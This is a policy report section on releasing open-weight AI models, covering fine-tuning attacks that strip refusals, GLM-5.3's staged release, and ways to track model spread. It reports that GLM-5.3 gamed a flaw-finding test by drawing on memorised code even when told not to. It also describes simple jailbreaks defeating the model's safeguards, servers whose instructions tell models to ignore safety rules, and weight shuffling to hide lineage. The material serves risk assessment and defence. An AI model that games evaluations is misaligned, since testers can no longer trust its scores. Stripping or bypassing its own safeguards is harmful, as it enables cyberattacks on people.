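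The defences did better when the researchers limited the attack to at most 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07, but reduced another's only to 0.41. Such defences could protect users whose fine-tuning data accidentally includes a little harmful material. Against a full-strength attack, the score still reached at least 0.82 even with the tuned defences.

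Other recent work gives developers little reason to rely on such training. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body whose staff helped write *Deep Ignorance*, says a few dozen training examples can undo current methods within minutes. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that methods simpler than fine-tuning can also get past these defences.

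Filtering has a better record, but it has not faced the same tests, because Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards that make a model refuse. O'Brien and colleagues say that attacks like theirs show the minimum an altered model can do, and that different attacks might recover more capability. A developer could reasonably use filtering or tamper-resistant training to make misuse harder, but neither method is yet reliable enough to justify publishing the weights of a model that would be too dangerous without it.

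### How much testing to require

Few developers could afford a study like OpenAI's for every release, and for many models it would be a waste of money. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should match their evaluations to the particular risks of open release, which tests designed for hosted models largely miss.

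*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests limiting the burden of testing by starting with simple questions and weighing what each further test would reveal against the effort of running it. A model that clearly fails an easy version of a dangerous task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to remove the model's refusals before drawing that conclusion, because a refusal could look like a lack of ability.

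Tse and colleagues would set the amount of testing by comparing the new model with the best hosted ones. A model that surpasses them would need the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them would go through a standard set of tests, and one well below them could have a simpler evaluation. A university publishing a small model would then not have to pay for million-dollar tests. But a general ranking may miss a specialised model with one dangerous skill, so cheap tests in each area of concern would still be worthwhile.

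The developer also has to decide what sort of attacker to imitate, because a model that is safe from a student working alone for a weekend may not be safe from a well-funded group working for a year. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) finds that developers often describe the attacker vaguely, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhang proposes that they specify six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss by stating the attacker's expertise and budget.

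Even a careful test can miss dangers. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Statistics help less here than in a beta test because attackers deliberately look for what the testers missed. A test that succeeds in making the model dangerous is still very informative, since the developer can then withhold the weights.

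Few developers publish results of this kind. Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met the first four standards they proposed, and most met none. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing what their models could do without safeguards. It noted that Meta generally gave no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. Transformer reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

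Some of these companies may have run tests and kept the results private, since a detailed report could help attackers and a bad result could embarrass the company. OpenAI dealt with the risk of helping attackers by publishing its scores and assumptions while withholding the altered weights and training details. Other developers could do the same, which would let a hospital or a government compare two models before choosing one.

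## Choosing between hosted access, staged release and free download

A developer that has finished testing a model can keep it private, give the weights to everyone, or choose one of several arrangements in between. Most of these intermediate arrangements still allow open release later. They differ in what the developer can learn from other people's use of the model and what it can undo after finding a fault.

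| Form of release | What the developer can learn | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, for vetted partners | What a few experts find when they look for faults | It can end the partners' access. |
| Hosted, for the public | How ordinary users behave, and some attackers | It can block users, repair the model or switch it off. |
| Hosted fine-tuning | What customers try to turn the model into | It can close accounts and delete altered versions. |
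| Gated download | Who applied for the weights, and why | It can turn away new applicants. Existing copies keep working. |
| Split or hardware-locked model | Perhaps which machines ask for a key | It can withhold the missing part or the key, until someone breaks the lock. |
| Full weights | What users choose to report | It can remove its own page. |

In hosted fine-tuning, customers train the model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, argues that this offers most of the benefits of openness while still letting the provider monitor use and cut people off. The company sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The company accepts that customers can do more harm by fine-tuning a model than by only sending it questions. Hosted fine-tuning also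 does not help a hospital that cannot send patients' records to an outside server.

With a gated download, people apply for the weights and the developer decides whom to approve. A single careless or disloyal recipient can end that control by leaking the weights. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights where anyone could copy them.

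A developer could also publish a model that is incomplete or locked. Researchers have trained small models that keep chosen abilities in separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the download. Others have proposed encrypting the weights so that a graphics chip can run them only with an authorised key. Tse and colleagues point out that nobody has yet shown either method working on a model near the leading edge. A lock that needed regular contact with the developer would also reduce the independence that makes people want the weights.

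In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and decides each time whether to continue. OpenAI made the idea well known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce misleading text. In February it published only a version less than a tenth of the full size. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers at Brown University had trained and published a similar model. A staged release achieves less if other people publish a similar model before it ends.

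*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to releasing today's advanced models. It criticises treating openness as a goal in itself, even when nobody has established how to release a model safely.

### What a month's wait is worth

Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights today or host the model for a month first. Let p be the chance that a month of hosting reveals a serious fault. Let H be the harm that fault would do if it appeared after an open release, and h the smaller harm it would do under hosting before the developer could step in. Let B be the benefit people lose by waiting a month for the weights.

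If the developer publishes today, the expected harm from such a fault is pH. If it waits, the expected harm falls to ph, but people lose B. Faults that a month of hosting would not reveal do the same harm either way, so they drop out of the comparison. Waiting pays when

p(H − h) > B

With p = 0.05, H = 200 and h = 20, the left side is 0.05 × (200 − 20) = 9. The developer should therefore wait if people lose less than 9 from the delay, measured in the same units as the harm.

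The hardest number to estimate is p, because it combines the chance that a fault exists with the chance that a month of use exposes it. Suppose the chance of a fault is 10% and a month would expose it half the time, so p = 0.05. After a month without trouble, the chance that a fault exists falls to about 5.3%, so a second month of waiting is worth only 4.7. After two months without trouble, a third is worth 2.4. If people lose 3 from each month of delay, the developer should wait two months and then publish. This assumes that enough people are using the hosted model for a fault to show, and waiting longer adds little if hardly anyone is.

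The formula leaves out one benefit of waiting. A developer may already know that its model is dangerous, for example because it is good at finding flaws in other people's software. Hosting the model first would then reveal little, but the delay gives the owners of that software time to fix the flaws, so the model does less harm when the weights come out. The harm avoided should be added to the 9.

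### How marginal risk changes the answer

An estimate of the harm from a release should include only the harm that the release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a way to estimate this marginal risk. An assessor describes a specific threat, examines how much of it exists without open models and how well current defences cope, and then assesses what the open model adds. Many of the earlier misuse studies they examined skipped parts of this comparison.

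If an equally dangerous model is already free to download, much of the misuse would happen anyway. If three-quarters of it would, H falls from 200 to 50 and h from 20 to 5, so a month's wait is worth 0.05 × 45, or 2.25. If people lose 3 for each month of delay, the developer should now publish at once.

The usual reply is that small additions accumulate. Suppose each of ten successive releases adds 20 to the harm people can do, or 2 if the model is hosted. Waiting a month is worth only 0.9 for each release, so no developer waits. After the tenth, the total has risen by 200, the same increase that justified waiting in the first example.

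A developer can guard against this by comparing its model with what people could download on a fixed date, such as a year earlier, as well as with the latest rival model. Tse and colleagues recommend reviewing the overall trend periodically for the same reason. But the tenth developer would achieve little by holding back alone, because the other nine models would still be available. The reply is therefore a better argument for developers to agree on a limit in advance than for any one of them to wait. It applies more strongly to a company that made several of the earlier models itself.

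### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Z.ai partner, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

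Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2's base model further and having it practise security tasks in controlled environments. Even so, Z.ai wrote in the *GLM-5.3* model card that the model's cyber ability had "developed faster than we expected". The explanation in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* is that Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, and its ability to exploit them grew even more than its ability to find them.

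An exploit is a working attack that takes advantage of a flaw. The table gives Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3, its predecessor and two rivals: Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model at the time, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: turning flaws into exploits | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
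| ExploitGym: exploits completed in six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

On these figures, the marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3 depends on which skill is measured and which model it is compared with. GLM-5.3 was only slightly better at finding flaws than models people could already download. It was far better than Kimi K3 at building exploits, though well behind Mythos 5. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, as Baptista and Chen note, so most criminals could not have used it instead. Kimi K3 is the better comparison for them, and by that measure GLM-5.3 added substantially to the risk.

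*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm about such models may exceed the threat. It cites tests of Kimi K3 by American and British government institutes, presented in July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, in 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best hosted models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. This result is reassuring about Kimi K3, but much less so about a model that scored far higher on the same benchmark a month later.

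Before the announcement, Z.ai had already tested the model with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several Chinese security firms, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). The trials uncovered 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. During the delay, Z.ai first let selected security partners use the model in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service. It published the weights on 28 August. By 6 September, Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

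*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections that Z.ai added: screening requests for signs of danger, monitoring the model's work and training the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. Z.ai also promised to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, which it can do on its own servers but not on anyone else's. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release.

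Z.ai released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence while the larger model was still on hold. Delaying one model does less good if a related model with similar capabilities is available, so a developer needs to test all the related models before releasing any of them.

### What outside testers found

Other organisations published their findings only after the weights were released. The first was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, which reported on 17 September that it had found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

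Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits without human help. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, but accepted that defenders could benefit too. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reported that GLM-5.3 came close on exploit tests to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April. A gap of four or five months between the two models would fit the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on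 Cyber?*, that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

Anthropic sells hosted models that compete with GLM-5.3, and its findings support its policy of restricting the most capable ones. OpenAI has a similar interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, warned about models like GLM-5.3 three days after Z.ai's announcement. Anthropic's comparison with Claude also partly reflects how the models were released, since a hosted model can have filters and account checks around it.

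Two later evaluations make it harder to attribute Anthropic's findings to commercial interest. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each required several dependent steps, such as breaking into one program and using it to reach other machines. The model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). It still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, in line with Z.ai's own figures (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超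 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which could help it spot the change. It repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when told not to. A high score for finding flaws in public code may therefore exaggerate how well a model would do on code it has never seen. Irregular had seen closed models use memory in the same way, so their scores may be exaggerated too. Memorised code does not explain the three completed attacks, in which the model had to move through simulated networks and recover from failures.

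### What two weeks could have revealed

Two weeks was easily long enough to discover that the safeguards were weak. If a technique works 64% of the time, the chance that ten independent tries all fail is 0.36¹⁰, or about one in 27,000. A partner who tried the techniques Anthropic used would have noticed within a day. Z.ai may have known and decided that stronger refusals were not worth a longer delay, since anyone with the weights could remove them by fine-tuning. That view of refusals is defensible, but it would leave the company relying on the model's limited abilities, or on other people's defences, to prevent harm.

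A full outside evaluation is harder to fit into two weeks. NIST (2026) released CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model's release, and CAISI's findings on GLM-5.3 came 20 days after Z.ai released the weights. An evaluator with early access could have given Z.ai preliminary results sooner. Rare faults and unexpected uses would mostly have stayed hidden, because there were few vetted partners and the public had access to the hosted model for less than two weeks.

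Z.ai already knew that the model was good at attacking software, so much of the value of waiting was that it gave people time to repair flaws. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details. Two weeks is short by comparison, especially for the volunteers who maintain some of the affected projects, although Z.ai may have reported many flaws before the announcement. Anthropic's partners had also found more than 10,000 flaws with Mythos Preview since April. That work will have left fewer flaws for GLM-5.3 to find, but only where the owners installed the repairs.

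A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on stronger defences. This is a reason to expect little from withholding one model permanently, but a weaker objection to withholding it temporarily, because defences take time to build. Z.ai could also have offered defenders much of the benefit without publishing the weights. On the day of the announcement, it invited open-source maintainers to have a GLM model scan their code for flaws, which a hosted service can do. Defenders with confidential data, such as Hugging Face after its intrusion, would still have a reason to want the weights.

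### Sorting releases into green, yellow and red

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 offers a way to make such decisions more consistently. Tse and colleagues place each model in one of three zones before its release:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have maliciously altered. | Publish the full weights with documentation, and watch for reports of harm. |
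| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the download sites take protective measures. | Restrict or stage the release, for example through vetted researchers, approved users or a hosted service. |
| Red | The model crosses a limit set in advance for a danger such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again. |

To choose a zone, a developer considers where people will run the model, who might cause harm with it, what it would enable them to do, and how well society could withstand the damage. A model can move from yellow to green without changing if society becomes better able to withstand the damage. For example, the same weights become less dangerous if the owners of vulnerable software repair it.

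The developer also has to consider different kinds of attacker together, because an open release reaches all of them at once. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a large model's safeguards, but a professional team can do it once and upload the result for everyone else. This is another reason for the lower warning levels that Tse and colleagues recommend for open-weight models.

They give no formula for combining the four considerations and call for a "holistic judgment". That is reasonable, since nobody can measure society's resilience on the same scale as a model's hacking skill. But two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones, and a company eager to publish its model could convince itself that the model belongs in the green zone.

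The framework uses GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release, citing Z.ai's announcement on X. Z.ai made the model and also helped write the framework. The two-week delay fits the yellow zone. But once the weights were public, most of the restrictions that make a yellow-zone risk tolerable were gone, so Z.ai needed reason to think that even altered versions posed an acceptable risk. The model card reports many capability scores, but none for a version with its refusals removed. OpenAI had published tests of that kind for gpt-oss a year earlier.

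Before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines trained versions to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than open-weight models people could already download. It also ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access to look for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous technical abilities and attempts by the model to evade control. The company concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk. Because this argument considers only added risk, it works only while stronger open-weight models exist. The company says its approach will have to change as its models approach the leading edge.

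For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes releasing access in stages. Defenders would get early hosted access to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model to build protective tools, and vetted safety researchers could study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before any open release, to show how people try to misuse the model while the developer can still stop them. At each step, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, which might mean never publishing the weights.

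The company has not yet said what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, and it plans to publish conditions for stopping. A delay would be easier to judge if it depended on such conditions rather than on a set number of weeks. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai could have promised to withhold the weights until the owners of the most widely used software had fixed the serious flaws its partners had found, or until an outside evaluator had tested a version of the model with refusals removed. Meeting either condition might have taken longer than two weeks, and Z.ai should then have considered how the extra wait would disadvantage legitimate users.

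## Counting copies and observing use

Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads for GLM-5.3, which is the number of times computers requested a certain file, not the number of people who downloaded the model. A developer has to combine several partial measures to learn how far a model has spread and what people do with it.

### Downloads

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site adds one download each time its servers receive a request for a particular file, by default a small settings file called config.json. Counting a single file prevents a model split into dozens of files from registering dozens of downloads. But requests for only the file's details also count, so a program that checks whether its copy is up to date can add a download without transferring any weights.

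For datasets, Hugging Face counts everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. It describes no such grouping for models. It also counts every file in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, so a person who downloads all ten compressed versions on a page adds ten downloads.

Other quirks make the count too low. Someone who downloads only the weights, without the settings file, may not be counted, according to a forum answer in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*. Another forum post, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, reports that the all-time total for some models fell from one day to the next, which a running total should never do.

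OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month. Suppose that between 50% and 90% of them were automated or repeated. This is an assumption, but it is easy to see how the share could be high: a thousand automated testing systems that each requested the file 100 times a day would produce three million downloads in a month by themselves. The number left would be between

3 million × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3 million and 3 million × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 million

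Even that does not measure the number of users. A hospital may download the model once for 5,000 staff, while an enthusiast downloads it to three machines and someone else deletes it after an afternoon. People who copy the files from a colleague, or get a compressed version from another page, are not counted on OpenAI's page. The monthly figure also leaves out anyone who downloaded the model earlier and still runs it. The true number of users could be above or below the range, which makes it difficult to apply any law whose duties depend on that number.

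Download counts are more useful for comparing models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traces weekly downloads back to June 2020, using internal Hugging Face data that leaves out duplicates. The researchers' public dashboard uses the less precise public counts and gives only slightly different results, so duplicates may not distort the broad trends much. They could still distort a comparison between two models if companies use one heavily in automated tests.

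A model may also attract many downloads without appearing in any public application, as *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) notes. That study looks for applications in Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people publish working demonstrations, so it would miss a tool that a company built for its own staff.

### Derivatives and their ancestry

People who upload an altered model to Hugging Face can add a tag that names the model they started from. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of the open-model ecosystem, uses these tags to count derivatives. It includes only those with more than five downloads and leaves out copies merely converted to run on a personal computer. Leaving out conversions makes sense for a study of new development, but a developer who wants to know how many versions need a repair would have to count them too.

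The tag is also optional, and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face name no parent. Researchers can often identify the parent anyway by comparing the models' weights.

A model begins training with random weights. Fine-tuning changes the finished weights only slightly, so a derivative still resembles its parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test statistically whether two models were trained separately. Each layer of a model contains thousands of small components called hidden units. Their order is arbitrary, because anyone can rearrange them, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. Units in the same position in two separately trained models would therefore match only by chance, while those in a fine-tuned copy still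 line up with the parent's.

The test measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles the units of one model T times and measures again after each shuffle. If k of the shuffled versions are at least as similar as the original, then

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

When none of 999 shuffles is as similar as the original, p is 0.001, which means two unrelated models would produce a result that extreme once in a thousand tests.

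Zhu and colleagues used faster versions of this test on all 210 pairs among 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One derivative had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its parent. But a person who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. The researchers therefore developed a second test that first matches the units by similarity. It gives no exact probability, but it separated related from unrelated models even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) proposes another score that shuffling does not affect. In its experiments, shuffling removed more than 93% of the signal from a simple comparison of weights.

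Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, is harder to trace because the result comes from several models. If a merged model is 60% one model and 40% another, its weights are roughly a 60/40 average of theirs, so a program can solve for the percentages. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool does this from a sample of the weights. In one test, it recovered the published proportions of a merge to within 0.011.

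The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full download is about 15 gigabytes. It found the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. By the rule of three, the false-match rate could be as high as 3/107, or 2.8%. At that rate, one comparison for each of the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face would produce about 81,000 false matches. This bound is optimistic because the 107 comparisons involved only 15 suspect models and so were not independent.

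A false match can be damaging. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between measurements of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, the group's files disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis. Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to return no result when the evidence is unclear, accepting that it would miss some derivatives.

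Comparing weights cannot detect distillation, because the new model starts from random weights and learns only from another model's answers. Heavy pruning, which removes many of a model's weights, also made the test in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) much less accurate.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though a careful person can evade it. According to the paper, the main obstacle is getting download sites to adopt them. A site could test each new upload against a list of well-known models, which would take much less computation than comparing every model with every other. Casper and colleagues estimate that a full family tree of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons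 with current methods.

### Traffic at hosting companies

Many people use an open-weight model without downloading it, by paying a company to run it for them. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to such companies, publishes the number of requests and tokens for gpt-oss-120b over time. Unlike a download count, these figures are evidence that people are using the model.

Traffic is still a poor guide to how many people use a model. A coding agent that uses ten million tokens overnight generates as much traffic as 5,000 people who each use 2,000. OpenRouter also offers a free version of gpt-oss-120b, which may attract people who would not pay for it. *The ATOM Report* uses OpenRouter's figures for the ten open models with the most traffic each month, so a specialised model with a few thousand users would probably never appear.

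A marketplace's figures leave out customers who deal directly with a cloud company and anyone who runs the model on their own machines. The hosting company can examine the requests it receives, as far as its privacy terms allow, but the model's developer learns only what the host chooses to share.

### Scanning for exposed servers

Ollama is a free program for running models on one's own computer. By default it accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Researchers can then find these exposed copies by sending requests to large numbers of internet addresses and recording which ones respond.

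SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, worked with Censys, a company that maps the internet, to scan for exposed servers running AI models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. The researchers also collected information that the servers returned about their models and settings. The Hacker News (2026), which covered the results in January, put a little over 30% of the exposed servers in China.

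The headline figure is a total for the whole period, and many of the servers appeared only briefly. About 36% of them (63,000) were observed only once, while about 13% (23,000) accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. The 23,000 figure is more useful than the total for estimating how much computing power an attacker could borrow on a given day.

Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families, in that order, whether the researchers counted observations, servers or days online. Alibaba and Google had released successors to Qwen2 and Gemma2 during 2025, so many people were evidently still running older models. About 48% of the servers advertised that their models could call tools, so they could potentially run code or operate other software. At least 201 servers used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number may be higher, because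 the researchers could read only the instructions that a server revealed.

It was often unclear who was responsible for a server. Depending on the method, 16% to 19% of the servers could not be assigned to a type of network. A list of installed models also doesn't show what people ask them.

The scan also can't show how many people use Ollama, because it missed anyone who kept the default setting, and nobody knows what fraction of users changed it. People who expose a server are probably less careful or less experienced than a hospital's technical staff, so their choice of models may not be typical. Similar scans for the agent program OpenClaw have the same limitation.

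### Watermarks in the weights

A developer can also look for a model's output. A text watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. In a common design, the program that generates the text uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, then favours the green ones.

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of 200 tokens will contain about 50 green tokens. A text with 80 would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries, so anyone running the detector can be fairly confident that the text came from the watermarked model.

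The provider of a hosted model can add the watermark as it generates each answer, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out that step. Researchers have therefore trained models to imitate watermarked text, so that the preference for green tokens becomes part of the weights.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tests how well such watermarks survive the changes people commonly make. The table gives the results for one watermark in Llama 2, with the detector set to wrongly flag 5% of unmarked texts.

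| Change to the model | Watermarked texts detected |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 98% to 99% |
| Removal of half the weights in the pruned layers | 98% to 100% |
| Equal merge with the unwatermarked original | 50% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 75% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% |

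The watermark survives compression because a compressed model is meant to behave like the original. Fine-tuning is meant to change the model's behaviour, and it can erase the watermark even when the user doesn't know it is there.

In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) simulated a merge at each step of the watermark's training. This raised detection by 25 percentage points on average with one common merging method. But detection still fell from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on the subject a model had been fine-tuned for, with the false-alarm rate set at 1%.

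This makes it hard to use watermarks to measure how much text a model produces. Suppose a detector flags a share f of the pages on a website, catches a share d of the watermarked ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest. The share of pages that came from the model is then

(f − 0.01) / (d − 0.01)

If the detector flags 3% of the pages and catches 98% of watermarked text, the model wrote an estimated 2% of the pages. If most of the text came from fine-tuned versions and the detector catches only 20%, the estimate rises to more than 10%. The developer can't choose between these estimates because it doesn't know which versions people used. A watermark is better suited to investigating a particular document, because a strong match is evidence that the model wrote it, although the lack of one proves little.

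### Surveys and incident reports

A survey can count people, unlike the technical measures. But many people don't know which model is inside the software they use, and employees may not admit to using tools their employer hasn't approved. Surveys are also imprecise about rare products. If ten people in a random sample of 1,000 use a model, the true share could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4), a report based on three workshops and 87 papers, describes a similar problem with asking users for feedback. One workshop participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when unhappy. The report deliberately leaves out the spread of models, so it doesn't cover how to count copies, but it explains why it is hard to learn what happens when people use them.

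Incident reports describe harm that someone noticed, connected with an AI system and reported. Rao and colleagues found that incident databases use different criteria, and that companies have little incentive to contribute. Participants in their study thought the records depended heavily on news coverage. Some harms may also be spread over thousands of people, with no single case serious enough for anyone to notice.

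A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, as it was for Whisper's invented sentences. Even a person who notices harm from a downloaded model may not know which version caused it. Incident reports are still valuable because one well-documented case can reveal a fault that download counts would not, but developers can't use them to work out how often the fault occurs.

### Reports sent by the software

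Weights cannot send data about their use, but the program that runs them can. For example, it might send its developer a weekly message with its version number, the name of the model and a random number that identifies the installation. The developer could then count active installations and see how many still used an old version. Participants in NIST's workshops thought developers could learn more from such data, known as telemetry, than they currently do.

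The count would depend on how many people leave the reporting on. If 100,000 installations report, the total is 125,000 if 80% of users allow reporting, but 500,000 if only 20% do. Users of an open-source program can also delete the reporting code, and people with confidential data or criminal plans have the most reason to do so.

More detailed reports are more useful but reveal more about the user. Even an identifier with no personal information can reveal who a person is when combined with the times and details of their activity. A law firm might agree to report its version number each week but not which documents its lawyers summarised. Rao and colleagues discuss tools that give developers only summaries of many conversations, which reduces the risk but hides details that might explain a particular failure. For software that people run on their own machines, a developer could reasonably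 ask users before collecting anything beyond the version number, and let them read each report before it is sent.

### Private, offline use

If a hospital copies a model to a machine with no internet connection, the developer may see only one download. The hospital can fine-tune the model, use it for years and never upload the fine-tuned version, so an ancestry test has nothing to examine. Internet scans can't reach the machine, and a watermark helps only if some of the text the model generates leaves the hospital.

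A developer cannot estimate this hidden use by scaling up the use it can observe, because hidden users differ from visible ones. People who publish their fine-tuned models want others to find them. Hospitals and law firms may stay offline to protect confidential information, while a criminal may do so to avoid being caught, and the developer cannot tell them apart.

Private use sometimes becomes known because the user discloses it, as Hugging Face did after using GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion into its systems. Another organisation could have used the model in the same way without telling anyone, including its developer, Z.ai.

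## Responding to sudden adoption: the OpenClaw case

In late January 2026, thousands of people installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had started two months earlier as a weekend project. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. The user connects it to a model and decides what else it can access, such as email, files, a web browser or the command line. Steinberger had to make OpenClaw safer while it was spreading, and he had no control over the copies people had already installed.

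### From weekend project to 100,000 stars

The code's public history begins on 24 November 2025, when the program was called Warelay and only relayed WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026) traced its later names through that history: Clawdis from 3 December, Clawdbot from early January, Moltbot from 27 January and OpenClaw from 30 January. Steinberger gave up the name Clawdbot because Anthropic's lawyers objected to its similarity to Claude, and he dropped Moltbot because he had never much liked it.

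In the post announcing OpenClaw's final name, Steinberger reported more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and two million visitors in one week. A star is a bookmark, so it shows interest but not use. By 15 February, the project had 196,000 stars and 600 people had contributed code. By 26 August, it had about 388,000 stars and people had copied the code 81,000 times on GitHub, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

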